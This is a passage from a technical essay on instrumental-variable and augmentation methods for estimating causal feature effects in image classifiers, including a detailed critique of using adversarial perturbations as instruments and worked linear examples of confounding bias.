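E[(r² − σ²) · f(x + r)] / σ⁴ = E[f″(x + r)]

for a single input, and

E[r₁ · r₂ · f(x + r)] / σ⁴ = E[∂²f / ∂x₁∂x₂]

for two. The first formula gives 2 for the square and the second gives 1 for the product, both correct. But a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and therefore about 4.7 million pairs of values, and products of noise terms are more variable than single ones. Checking all the pairs is hardly practical for pixels, though it might be for a few dozen named features.

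### Choosing the size of the noise

With small noise, the linear estimate gives the local gradient, which is erratic in many networks. Smilkov and colleagues measured the slopes for one pixel along a short line from a picture to a copy that looks identical to people. The slopes changed sharply even though the network classified every picture on the line correctly. Larger noise averages out these fluctuations. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the explanations for two pictures differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the pictures, where G is the network's steepest slope and σ is the noise level. Doubling the noise halves this bound.

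Very small noise also makes the estimate less precise if the output is random, as it is with CiiV's masks and brightness offsets. Output fluctuations with variance s² add s²/(2σ²) to the variance of each pixel's estimate from one pair of copies, so halving σ quadruples this term.

Large noise makes photographs look like television static, so the average slope describes how the network responds to pictures that no camera would produce. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, but add that the best level depends on the picture. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knows what the correct map looks like, and people may prefer a clean map that highlights the animal even if another map describes the network more accurately.

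Even their moderate noise is large by the standards of adversarial attacks. In a 32-by-32 colour picture, noise of 15% changes the picture by a Euclidean distance of about 8.3, while an attack limited to 8/255 per pixel value can change it by at most about 1.7. An average slope at this noise level is therefore weak evidence of how the network behaves in the small region an attacker searches.

Pixel values also have limits, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that noisy copies should stay within them. If a pixel is white, cutting values off at white cancels every upward draw, and the covariance between the noise and the pixel, Cov(R, X), falls to about σ²/2. Dividing by σ² would then give half the correct slope. The full instrumental-variable ratio divides by Cov(R, X) instead, which corrects the error and gives the average slope over the darker values that the pixel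 can take.

### Solving for the whole curve

Instead of settling for an average slope, one can try to recover f itself. Hartford and colleagues use the example of air travel, where X is the ticket price, Y the number of tickets sold and R the cost of fuel. A large conference, unknown to the analyst, raises both demand and prices, so it is a confounder. Since fuel costs have nothing to do with conferences, averaging Y = f(X) + C at a given fuel cost leaves

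E[Y | R] = E[f(X) | R],

if C has mean 0. Average sales at each fuel cost must equal the average of f over the prices that airlines charge at that cost. The data supply the left-hand side and the distribution of prices, and f is the unknown.

This problem is ill-posed, which means that tiny errors in the data can cause huge errors in the solution. Averaging smooths out the details of f, and solving the equation has to bring them back. For example, let X = R + U, where U is normal with variance 1, independent of R and correlated with the confounder. If f(x) = sin(kx), then

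E[f(X) | R] = e^(−k²/2) · sin(kR).

A wave with k = 1 keeps 61% of its height, one with k = 3 keeps 1.1%, and one with k = 5 keeps less than a thousandth of a percent. An error of 0.01 in the estimated average of Y could appear in f as a false wave with k = 3 and height 0.9. Every practical method has to rule out such waves by favoring smooth or simple solutions. An instrument with only two values, such as stormy and calm days, gives two equations, which a great many curves satisfy.

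A tempting shortcut is to copy two-stage least squares: predict X from R, then train a network to predict Y from the predicted X. This works for a linear f because the average of f(X) is then f of the average X. For a nonlinear f it generally fails, and econometricians call the mistake the "forbidden regression". With X = R + U as before and f(x) = x³, the prediction of X is R, but the average outcome is

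E[(R + U)³ | R] = R³ + 3R.

The second stage would therefore learn x³ + 3x, whose slope at 0 is 3 instead of 0. More data would not help.

DeepIV, the method of Hartford and colleagues, averages the outputs of f instead of its inputs. A first network learns the distribution of X for each value of R, using a mixture of normal distributions when X is continuous. A second network, h, approximates f. For each observation, the program draws several values of X from the first network, averages h over them and adjusts h to bring this average closer to Y. The adjustment multiplies two averages, one of h and one of its derivatives with respect to the network's parameters. The two averages must use separate draws, because sharing them would bias the product.

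For images, the first network would have to learn a distribution over thousands of pixels. *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (2020) proposes a method, DFIV, that avoids this by writing f as a weighted sum of features, f(x) = Σ wₖ · φₖ(x), where a network computes the features φₖ. Because f is linear in the features, it is valid to predict each feature from the instruments and substitute the predictions into the sum. Training alternates between this first stage and a second stage that fits the outcome and improves the features.

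In the image test, X is a 64-by-64 image of a heart. The heart's size, rotation and horizontal position are the instruments, and its vertical position is the hidden confounder. DFIV outperformed the other methods compared, including DeepGMM, which trains two networks against each other. DeepIV gave no meaningful predictions, which the paper attributes to the forbidden regression and the large number of pixels.

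This test is easier than it looks. In the version that *Outcome-Aware Spectral Feature Learning for Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) describes, the true f adds up squared pixel values, weighted by their distance from the vertical centre line. Moving the heart up or down doesn't change that sum, so f depends only on the three properties that the instruments control. The same paper classifies the standard test as a "good" case, in which f lies among the patterns that the instruments reveal most clearly, like the wave with k = 1. When the researchers replaced f with a function that matched those patterns less well, a method that learns only those patterns did much worse than DFIV. Adding information about the outcome made that method match or slightly outperform DFIV.

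The original DFIV also took a lot of computation to train and needed large batches of data. *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization* (Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) removes both limitations with a way of updating the network's last layer that takes less computation, and reports better results.

If X is the whole picture and Y the classifier's output, f is the network itself, so there is nothing to solve for.

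### More pixels than instruments

A picture has thousands of pixel values, and a linear estimate needs at least as many instruments as treatments. With instruments R₁ to Rₘ and pixels X₁ to X_d, the linear model gives one equation per instrument:

Cov(Rⱼ, Y) = β₁ · Cov(Rⱼ, X₁) + … + β_d · Cov(Rⱼ, X_d).

With three instruments and 3,072 pixel values, at least 3,069 dimensions of the estimate are undetermined. One instrument cannot separate the effects of even two pixels. If a random brightness offset raises both pixels by 1 and the output by 3, their effects could be 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 10 and −7, since the offset only measures the effect of brightening both together. CiiV's loss has the same limitation because it reduces each mask to a single number, its coverage. Independent noise on every pixel supplies enough instruments but requires the many copies calculated above.

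The heart pictures have 4,096 pixels and only three instruments, but they vary in just four properties. Real photographs vary in far more ways, so researchers often compress the treatment into a few numbers before estimating its effect. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that this can violate exclusion. Suppose that feature A varies widely across pictures and feature B hardly varies, that the output is A + 5B, and that the instrument raises both features by 1. A compression that keeps what varies most retains A and drops B. The ratio for A is then 6 instead of 1, because the instrument also affects the output through B.

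Their remedy is to use the instruments to choose the compression. In the linear version, they regress the treatment on the instruments to find the directions in which the instruments move it, and keep only those. In a simulation, they used the estimates to choose a change to the treatment that should raise the outcome. Changes chosen with their method consistently raised it, whereas ordinary compression followed by instrumental-variable regression led to changes that lowered it. Their method still provides no information about directions in which the instruments don't move the picture.

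If the slopes vary, a linear estimate can be misleading even with enough instruments. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) extends the average-slope result to several treatments. If each experiment shifts the treatments only slightly, the linear estimate is approximately an average of the gradients, weighted by how strongly each experiment moves each combination of treatments. Because of this weighting, the estimate for one feature can include another feature's effect. Suppose an instrument raises feature A by 1 in one group of pictures, and the output rises by 1. In a second group, an instrument raises both A and B by 1, and the output rises by 2 because the network is more sensitive to A there. B has no effect in either group, but the linear equations are β_A = 1 and β_A + β_B = 2, so the estimated effect of B is 1.

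### Instruments computed from the data

Researchers who lack instruments sometimes construct them from variables they already have. Economists often use the product of two observed variables. They control for each variable separately and assume that the product affects the outcome only through the treatment. Stewart (2025), in *Constructing an Instrument as a Function of Covariates*, examines what happens if that assumption is slightly wrong.

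Let A and B be independent observed variables with mean 0 and variance 1, let C be an independent confounder, and take R = A · B as the instrument, with

X = AB + C and Y = 2X + h · AB + 3C.

The true effect of X is 2, but the ratio is 2 + h. Controlling for A and B separately doesn't help, because neither is correlated with their product. Stewart proves that if the instrument is a nonlinear function of the observed variables, then for any amount of bias, some continuous relationship between those variables and the outcome produces exactly that bias. This holds even if the treatment's effect is linear.

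Stewart then simulated data from four nonlinear models in the economics literature, each with a true average effect of 1, and analysed the data with product instruments. The average estimates were 1.38, 0.55, 1.45 and 0.48. For three of the four models, the 95% confidence interval excluded the true value.

An instrument computed from a picture's own features carries the same risk, and networks make it worse because they combine features nonlinearly at every layer. If the instrument is brightness times sharpness, the network may well respond to that combination directly. Noise from a random number generator avoids this problem because the network's nonlinearity affects which slopes the estimate averages but doesn't link the noise to the picture's other features. In another of Stewart's simulations, estimates that used an outside variable as the instrument stayed near the true effect no matter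 how nonlinear the observed variables' influence became.

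## Adversarial changes as the instrument

An attack such as PGD computes its changes from the picture, so they are not random in the way added noise is. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, nevertheless use these changes as an instrument. They also drop the linear model and train two networks against each other to find "causal features", activations that lead to the right class despite the attack. They then use these features to make other networks more robust.

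Let F be the activations of a feature layer for an unaltered picture. After an attack, the activations are X = F + R, where R is the change. R is the instrument, X is the treatment, and the causal feature Y is the outcome. Kim and colleagues take all of these from the last convolutional layer of an adversarially trained network. The confounder C is whatever makes networks vulnerable to attack. Kim and colleagues' candidates include excessive linearity, statistical fluctuations and "non-robust features", faint patterns that help predict the label but that an attacker can easily change.

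The approach follows the economist David Card's study of schooling and earnings, which used growing up near a college as the instrument. This makes it easier to get more education, but presumably doesn't affect earnings in other ways.

### Moments as a game

If h is the true effect of the treatment, the error Y − h(X) averages zero at every value of the instrument. It follows that

E[(Y − h(X)) · g(R)] = 0

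for any function g. Each choice of g gives one equation, called a moment condition, and the generalised method of moments looks for the h that comes closest to satisfying a chosen set of them. With h(X) = βX, g(R) = R and variables that average zero, the equation becomes Cov(R, Y) = β · Cov(R, X), which gives the instrumental-variable ratio. A nonlinear h requires many more equations, and it is hard to know which ones to choose.

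*Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2018) turned this choice into a game between a modeller, who picks h, and an adversary, who picks the test function g that exposes the largest violation. The two keep adjusting to each other. *Deep Generalized Method of Moments for Instrumental Variable Analysis* (Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel, 2019) introduced DeepGMM, a related method for neural networks.

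The adversary needs limits. Otherwise g could be zero everywhere except at one observed value of R, where it would only pick up the random error of a single observation. Multiplying g by a thousand would also make any violation look a thousand times larger. Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models*, therefore subtract a penalty, which in its simplest form gives

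min over h, max over g: E[(Y − h(X)) · g(R)] − E[g(R)²].

If the error averages m(R) at a given value of R, the adversary's best choice there is g(R) = m(R)/2, which scores m(R)²/4. The modeller can bring the total score to zero only by making the average error zero at every value of R.

In the earlier example, X = C + R + U and Y = 2X + 3C. If the modeller picks a slope of 3, as ordinary regression does, the error is 3C − X, which averages −R at each value of R. The adversary responds with g(R) = −R/2 and scores ¼. With the correct slope of 2, the error is 3C. This may be large for individual observations, but it is unrelated to the instrument R, so no test function scores above zero.

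Kim and colleagues chose this approach partly to avoid the ill-posedness of two-stage methods such as DeepIV, but the problem remains because the main guarantee from Dikkala and colleagues limits only the average error of h at each value of the instrument.

### Causal features have no labels

The game requires data on the outcome, Y. Card had records of people's earnings, but here Y is a causal feature, which nobody has ever observed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their conference slides and ask how to proceed.

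Kim and colleagues solve this by measuring errors at the end of the network. The layers after the feature layer convert any activations into class probabilities. Let p be the probability they assign to the correct label. A perfect causal feature would give p = 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the error of an estimated feature is 0 − log p. The method ignores the other classes, which have a target probability of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

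They also change the treatment. Instead of the attacked features F + R, the game uses F + g(R), in which the test function has distorted the change further. The estimator h receives g(R) and returns a corrected change, to which they add F so that the result stays close to activations the network can actually produce. For a picture of a frog, g might produce a change that makes the later layers see a car, and h would try to turn it into one that makes them see a frog. The score for one picture is

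−log p(F + h(g(R))) · log p(F + g(R)).

The first factor, −log p(F + h(g(R))), is never negative, and the second is never positive. The product is therefore never positive, and minimising it as printed would train h to give wrong answers. The slides mention an assumption that the moment is "semi-positive", which presumably means that the method uses the size of the product:

L(h) · L(g), with L = −log p in each case.

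For example, if the correct class has a probability of 0.1 with the distorted features and 0.8 after correction, the score is 2.30 · 0.22 ≈ 0.51. Raising the 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the score to 0.24.

L(h) is the ordinary classification error, so h is a network trained to recover the correct labels, with extra weight on the pictures that g has distorted most. This is no longer an instrumental-variable method. In the original game, positive and negative errors cancel if they are unrelated to the instrument. Here neither factor can be negative, so errors cannot cancel, and any uncertainty about the correct class increases h's loss.

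The confounding has disappeared as well. In an instrumental-variable problem, the treatment still varies at a given value of R because the confounder also affects it. But R completely determines g(R), as Kim and colleagues point out when they simplify their formula, so the confounder cannot affect what h receives once R is fixed.

### The limit on the test function

Kim and colleagues subtract |E[R − g(R)]|² from the score of the test function g to keep it from producing impossible activations. This penalises g if its average output differs from the average change the attack causes. They justify this penalty with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit pure noise.

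As printed, the penalty limits only the average. If g adds 10 to an activation for half the pictures and subtracts 10 for the other half, the penalty is zero. Dikkala and colleagues square each value before averaging, so such distortions can't cancel.

The penalty seems to help in practice. In tests on two datasets with VGG-16, an older 16-layer network, it reduced the measured gap between the ideal and estimated moments. It also made the predictions from h more balanced across classes, as measured by the ratio of the least predicted class's count to the most predicted class's count.

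### Does h find causal features?

Kim and colleagues used classification accuracy in place of the usual estimate of an average treatment effect. They fed several sets of features into the later layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and three kinds of attack. The distorted features F + g(R) gave the lowest accuracy, followed by the attacked features F + R. The corrected features F + h(g(R)) and F + h(R) gave much higher accuracy than either, and F + h(R) gave the highest.

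This is a low bar, because the corrected features include F, the features of the unaltered picture. An h that always returned zero would undo the attack completely, raising the accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 46.5% under PGD to 82.0%. Comparing the corrected features with F alone is therefore more informative.

The estimator may also be able to recover the true label from R, since the attack program uses that label to compute the change. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes a similar effect, called label leaking. Networks trained on FGSM examples were more accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, and the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the true label. That study found the effect with one-step attacks, but recovering the label is easier for h because it receives the change separately from the picture.

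Kim and colleagues also generated pictures to visualise the features. The pictures for F + h(R) resembled the correct object, while those for F + g(R) resembled something else. In one example, a fence turned into hens, and its red flowers became the birds' combs. In another, the people around a croquet ball turned into langurs. The pictures confirm that h and g do what their training rewards, but they would look the same if h had merely learned to undo the attack.

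### Testing the instrument

Kim and colleagues give evidence for each instrument condition, using three networks and three datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

| Condition | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | correlation between R and X | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Exclusion | accuracy when the later layers receive R alone | 0.0% in all nine cases |
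| Independence | accuracy on the attacked features | 21.5% to 56.7% |

The instrument R is almost certainly relevant, since X is F + R. But a correlation of 0.9 between R and X is surprisingly high for a subtle attack. If R and F were uncorrelated, R would have to vary about twice as much as F to produce that correlation. If R varied only half as much as F, the two would have to be correlated at almost 0.8, so the change would depend heavily on the picture.

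**Exclusion.** The change must carry information about the label, although Kim and colleagues read the 0% accuracy as a sign that the change alone has no effect on the prediction. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so a network that always gave the same answer, or guessed at random, would be right about 10% of the time. That is about 1,000 of the 10,000 test pictures, whereas a result that rounds to 0.0% means fewer than five. The change points away from the correct class, as one would expect of an attack. Anyone who sees the network's answer can therefore rule out the predicted class, and can do better still if the errors follow a pattern, for example if the network usually classifies attacked cats as dogs.

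Other studies also suggest that adversarial changes are informative. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), researchers altered pictures so that a network classified each one as a randomly chosen class, then labelled each picture with that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these pictures did well on ordinary test pictures, so it must have learned from the alterations. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports 74.5% accuracy in an experiment of this kind, and 23.2% when each alteration had to work on many pictures at once. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) finds patterns that people can recognise in adversarial changes.

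None of this proves that R is informative in the feature layer that Kim and colleagues used. Training a new classifier to predict the label from R alone would test this directly.

Exclusion also fails in the algebra. Kim and colleagues define the causal feature as F plus the output of h. For an attacked picture, this is F + h(R), and since F = X − R, it equals

X − R + h(R).

Two pictures with the same treatment X but different changes R generally have different outcomes. For instance, if X = 5 and h halves the change, the outcome is 4.5 when R = 1 and 4 when R = 2.

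**Independence.** Kim and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network's errors independent of the change, and cite the network's accuracy on attacked features as evidence. But accuracy doesn't measure independence. The ResNet-18 above misclassifies 18.0% of unaltered pictures, for which R is zero, and 53.5% of pictures under PGD, so its errors clearly depend on R.

Another reason for doubt is that an attack uses the picture, its label and the network to find the most damaging changes, so it will tend to alter a faint texture if the network relies on one. The non-robust features on the list of possible confounders therefore help to determine R, which adds an arrow from C to R in the causal graph.

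Suppose the instrument in the linear example depends on the confounder, so that R = N + ½C, where N is independent noise with variance 1, and X = C + R + U and Y = 2X + 3C as before. Then Cov(R, C) = 0.5 and Cov(R, X) = 1.75, so the instrumental-variable estimate is 2 + 3 · 0.5/1.75 ≈ 2.86. Ordinary regression gives about 3.06, so the instrument removes less than a fifth of the bias.

Lee, Kim and Ro drew such an arrow themselves a month after presenting this method. *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (2023) treats the unaltered picture as a common cause of the attack and the prediction, and makes the attack the treatment rather than the instrument. Since the picture is known, comparing different changes to the same picture could in principle restore independence. But this would leave little variation, because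 PGD's result varies only with its random starting point once the picture, label and network are fixed.

No table of accuracies could have settled whether the instrument is valid. *Non-testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018) proves that data can't reveal an invalid instrument if the treatment is continuous, as activations are, and nothing restricts how the treatment and outcome arise. Even weak restrictions make a test possible in theory. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) describes earlier tests for continuous treatments that assume linear effects. The case for the validity of such an instrument depends mainly on knowing how the instrument arises, and here that knowledge is evidence against validity. There seems to be no published reply to Kim and colleagues on these points.

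### Feeding the features back into training

The estimator h can't defend a network in use, because computing R requires the unaltered picture as well as the attacked one. Kim and colleagues therefore use it only during training, in a method they call CAFE, short for "causal features":

1. Attack a training picture and compute the causal features F + h(R).
2. Search for a small change to the original picture that makes the network's prediction match the one from the causal features. The change must stay within the same limit as an attack.
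3. Train the network with an existing defence, plus a penalty on the KL divergence between its predictions for the attacked picture and for the picture from step 2.

The search in step 2 finds an imperceptible change that helps the network, which is the reverse of an adversarial attack. Kim and colleagues include this search because h may return activations that no real picture could produce.

They added CAFE to ordinary adversarial training and to four stronger variants. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for unaltered and attacked pictures, MART gives more weight to pictures the network misclassifies, AWP perturbs the network's parameters as well as the pictures, and HELP adds training examples to preserve accuracy on unaltered pictures. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. WideResNet is a much larger network than ResNet-18.

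| Training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with CAFE | WideResNet | WideResNet with CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial (PGD) | 43.0 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 49.5 |
| TRADES | 46.1 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| MART | 45.5 | 46.2 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| AWP | 46.9 | 47.8 | 50.1 | 51.1 |
| HELP | 47.4 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 51.3 |

CAFE adds 3.2 and 3.9 points to ordinary adversarial training, but only 0.6 to 1.3 points to the stronger methods. A gain of 0.6 points is just 60 test pictures, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 45 combinations of network, dataset and defence, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. Results on unaltered pictures vary. With ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 82.6% for ordinary adversarial training and fell from 83.0% to 80.7% for TRADES.

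The largest gains may be partly due to a weak baseline. In their next paper, Lee and colleagues report 49.5% accuracy for ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, under AutoAttack with the same limit. That is 6.5 points more than the 43.0% in the CAFE comparison, and more than any ResNet-18 in the table reached with CAFE. For the later paper, they used a higher learning rate and stopped training early to prevent overfitting, so training settings can evidently affect accuracy twice as much as CAFE does.

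It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on h. One could skip the estimator, search directly for a small change that makes the network more confident in the correct label, and use the changed picture in step 3. If this worked as well, the benefit would come from training with helpful changes rather than from causal features.

Lee and colleagues later developed ADML, a method without an instrument. It starts from the observation that robustness differs greatly between classes, which fits poorly with the CAFE paper's assumption that it is consistently high for all pictures. ADML further trains an adversarially trained network, concentrating on attacks that succeed. It weights each of these by 1/p − 1, where p is the network's confidence in its wrong answer. An attack that succeeds with a confidence of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with a confidence of 0.9 only 0.11, so training focuses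 on attacks that only narrowly succeed. This raised the 49.5% for ResNet-18 to 55.6%, almost twice the gain from CAFE and from a higher starting point.

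## Noise added to images whose labels stay fixed

Researchers usually alter pictures long after someone has labelled them. This is a serious obstacle to estimating a feature's effect on the label, though not its effect on the classifier's output. Suppose we add random noise R to a recorded picture X to get X̃ = X + R, and keep the recorded label Y. The noise was added after labelling and is independent of the label, so Cov(R, Y) = 0. The instrumental-variable ratio is then zero for every feature, including both the cow and the grass.

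The zero effect of noise on fixed labels is either wrong or uninformative. If the noise changes something that determines the label, the recorded label is out of date and the true effect is not zero. If the noise leaves everything relevant intact, the effect really is zero, but whoever chose the noise had to know that in advance. Having people relabel the noisy images would be a genuine experiment, but few researchers can afford that for a large dataset.

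### Augmentation as an intervention

In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, posted in October 2025, Uzair Akbar and four co-authors use the uninformative case. Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of pictures with their original labels, usually to get more out of a small dataset. The paper uses it to counter confounding instead. In the experiments, the augmented dataset is no larger than the original, so extra data can't explain any improvement.

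Write the label as Y = f(X) + E, where f is the true label function and E stands for everything else, including the confounder. If the alteration never changes the value of f, then f(X̃) = f(X), and so

Y = f(X̃) + E.

The altered pictures with their old labels therefore look exactly as if someone had altered the pictures before the labels came about. This is called a soft intervention, which changes how X arises but, unlike do(X = x), doesn't remove the arrow from the confounder to X. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* had already described augmentation as equivalent to an intervention when it randomises the confounder itself, such as the background. Noise usually only weakens the confounder's influence.

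A small example shows how. Let X₁ be the shape of the animal and X₂ the amount of grass, with

Y = X₁ + C and X₂ = C + U,

where X₁, C and U are independent with variance 1. Grass has no effect on the label, but ordinary regression gives it a weight of Cov(X₂, Y) / Var(X₂) = 1/2. Now add noise of variance 8 to X₂. The covariance with Y is still 1, the variance rises to 10, and the false weight falls to 0.1. The weight of X₁ stays at 1, which is correct.

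Deleting X₂ would be simpler in this example. It would have the same effect as adding infinitely strong noise, and both require knowing that grass is irrelevant. In a photograph, however, no single number represents the grass or the camera angle, so neither can be deleted this way. Augmentation is still practical because a program can easily shift, rotate or recolour the whole picture.

### IV-like regression

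The random numbers that control the alteration meet the three usual conditions for an instrument by construction. But they fail the fourth condition in the 2025 paper because they carry no information about the outcome. Akbar and co-authors call such variables "IV-like".

An IV-like variable does not determine f, but it does rule out some candidates. With fixed labels, the average label is the same whatever the noise, so the average prediction should be too. A function that responds to grass fails this test if the noise changes the grass. A function that always gives the same answer passes it, however, as does any other function that ignores the alteration. The researchers therefore add the ordinary prediction error to the instrumental-variable loss:

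L(h) = E[(Y − E[h(X̃) | R])²] + α · E[(Y − h(X̃))²].

The first term favours functions whose average prediction doesn't vary with R. The second selects one of these that predicts the label well. A large α gives ordinary regression on augmented data, and an α close to zero gives almost pure instrumental-variable regression.

In the linear model with added noise, the first term equals a constant plus the variance that the noise causes in the prediction. Minimising L then gives the same weights as ordinary regression with noise whose variance is 1 + 1/α times as large. In the grass example, setting α = 0.1 raises the effective noise variance from 8 to 88, and the false weight drops from 0.1 to 1/90 (about 0.011). The researchers call this a worst-case version of the augmentation because the resulting function performs best against the most damaging alteration within a range that widens as α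 shrinks.

The loss closely resembles that of *Anchor regression* (2018), which penalises prediction errors that vary with an outside variable, such as the time or place of data collection. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) explains that this earlier estimator equals ordinary least squares when its parameter γ is 1 and moves towards two-stage least squares as γ grows. In the linear case, the combined loss is anchor regression with γ = 1 + 1/α. The newer method instead generates the outside variable with a random number generator, so it is always available.

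### When the alteration touches a cause

Everything depends on f being indifferent to the alteration. In the background example of the first section, X = C + R + U and Y = 2X + 3C, so the true effect is 2 and ordinary regression gives 9/3 = 3. Suppose nobody has recorded R, and a researcher adds fresh noise of variance v to X while keeping Y. The slope becomes

9 / (3 + v).

| Variance of the added noise | Estimated effect |
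|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 0.5 |

As the noise variance increases, the estimate falls past the correct value and continues towards zero. We can't tell from the data where to stop. We can identify 1.5 as the right variance only because we already know that the correct value is 2. The estimate falls faster with the combined loss, reaching 0.25 at a noise variance of 3 and α = 0.1.

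The estimate's initial fall seems to correct the bias only because the confounder had inflated the estimate. If Y = 2X − 3C, ordinary regression gives 1, which is below the true effect of 2, and adding noise of variance 3 lowers the estimate further to 0.5.

### When the bias falls

The 2025 paper proves that, in a linear model with normally distributed variables and added noise, augmentation that leaves f unchanged never increases the bias. In the same model, the combined loss never increases the bias relative to augmentation alone. Bias here means the average squared error of the estimated effect over the original, unaltered data. The researchers conclude that one may use such augmentation generously.

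According to the theorem, the bias falls strictly only if the noise moves the image in a direction correlated with the confounder. In the grass example, noise on X₂ meets this condition. Noise on a third feature unrelated to everything else would not, so it would leave the bias unchanged.

This condition is not quite right when features are correlated. Let B and C be independent with variance 1, and let A = B + C and Y = A + C. The true weights are 1 for A and 0 for B. Because C = A − B, ordinary regression fits Y = 2A − B perfectly, so both weights are wrong. B is uncorrelated with the confounder C, so by the stated condition noise on B shouldn't help. But adding noise of variance 1 to B changes the weights to 1.67 and −0.33, both closer to the truth. Whether noise helps depends on whether it acts where ordinary regression gets the weights wrong. The proof treats the two conditions as equivalent,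 but they may not be when features are correlated. The claim that the bias never rises is unaffected.

Neither version of the condition can be checked from the data, because the confounder and the true weights are unknown. The researchers suggest either using knowledge of the subject to choose augmentations or "carpet bombing", which means applying every augmentation that leaves the label function unchanged, in the hope that some will alter a spurious feature.

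The guarantee is also specific to added noise. In *Symmetry-Informed Causal Partial Identification*, Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) call estimation of this kind "generally fragile". They prove that in general the error can fall or rise, depending on the direction of an unobserved bias. In the grass example, the error rises if the augmentation fades the grass to a tenth of its normal strength instead of adding noise to it. The label function is unchanged, but regression on the faded pictures compensates by giving grass a weight of 5 instead of 0.5. On ordinary pictures, this false weight is ten times as large as it would be without augmentation.

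### A simulation with 31 known directions

The simulations in the 2025 paper used 32 features, 2,048 observations and randomly drawn effects. The noise acted in the 31 directions in which f does not change. Ordinary regression got worse as confounding increased. Augmentation came closer to the true effects, and the combined loss came closer still. Stronger noise helped, with diminishing returns, and the combined loss improved little on augmentation when the noise was very weak or very strong.

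Plain instrumental-variable regression was unstable and generally did poorly. It has 31 equations for 32 unknowns, and every equation has a zero on one side because the labels don't depend on the noise. The equations therefore determine the direction of f but not its length. In a finite sample, the noise is also slightly correlated with the labels by chance, and the method fits these chance correlations. For the same reason, the best α in the simulation was neither very small nor very large, although in an infinite sample a smaller α would always be at least as good.

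This test starts with most of the answer already known. The researchers constructed the noise using the true f, which they acknowledge nobody would have in practice. Knowing all 31 irrelevant directions leaves only one number to estimate, the strength of the effect in the remaining direction. Noise can't remove confounding in that direction because it must leave that direction unchanged. In other versions of the simulation, they kept each irrelevant direction with a probability of two thirds or one third, which is closer to what someone might realistically know, and they report results consistent with the first version.

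### Nine pixels and two hidden lights

Real images with a known confounder are rare, so Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf built a device to produce them, described in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis* (2017). A laptop screen shows a webcam image reduced to 3 by 3 pixels and enlarged to about 10 by 10 centimetres. A light sensor in front of the screen measures the brightness, Y. A towel over the screen and sensor keeps out daylight, which would be a second confounder. According to *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models* (2018), the webcam was pointed at a television.

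The confounder is a random voltage that controls two small lamps, one in front of the webcam and one in front of the sensor. Changing the voltage changes both the picture and the measured brightness, but part of the change in brightness does not come from the picture. Since the device records the voltage, regressing Y on the pixels and the voltage together gives the true effect of the pixels, if one assumes linearity, as *Causal Regularization* (2019) notes. Akbar and co-authors relaxed this assumption by allowing powers and products of pixel values, and in most of the 12 datasets, squares and products of two pixel values were enough. They then hid the voltage from every method.

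Their score compares a method's squared error with the squared error of assuming that the picture has no effect at all:

score = error / (error + error of assuming no effect).

A perfect estimate scores 0, and the assumption of no effect scores exactly 0.5. The averages over the datasets were as follows, with standard errors mostly between 0.06 and 0.09:

| Method | Rotations and flips | Shuffled pixels | Gaussian noise | All |
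|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary regression | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| augmentation | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.513 |
| combined loss | 0.623 | 0.527 | 0.639 | 0.509 |
| plain instrumental regression | 0.689 | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.640 |

Every kind of augmentation improved on ordinary regression, whose estimates were very bad, by more than the standard error. But no average in the table is below 0.5, and neither is that of any other method the researchers tried, including several designed to cope with changing conditions. Assuming that the picture has no influence on the sensor, without using the data, would have scored roughly the same as the best of these methods on average, or better.

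If all nine pixels light the sensor about equally, shuffling them doesn't change the true brightness, so the augmentation is valid. It also forces the regression to give all pixels nearly the same weight. But the lamp in front of the webcam presumably brightens the whole picture, and shuffling doesn't change the picture's total brightness, so the confounding in that total remains.

In the table, the combined loss is clearly better than plain augmentation only for Gaussian noise. It is slightly worse for rotations and shuffled pixels and almost equal for the combination, although the researchers state that it "dominates" plain augmentation. The row shows results for one of three rules for choosing α. The other two produce the same pattern, except that they do somewhat worse than plain augmentation on the combination.

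### Gaussian noise on every pixel

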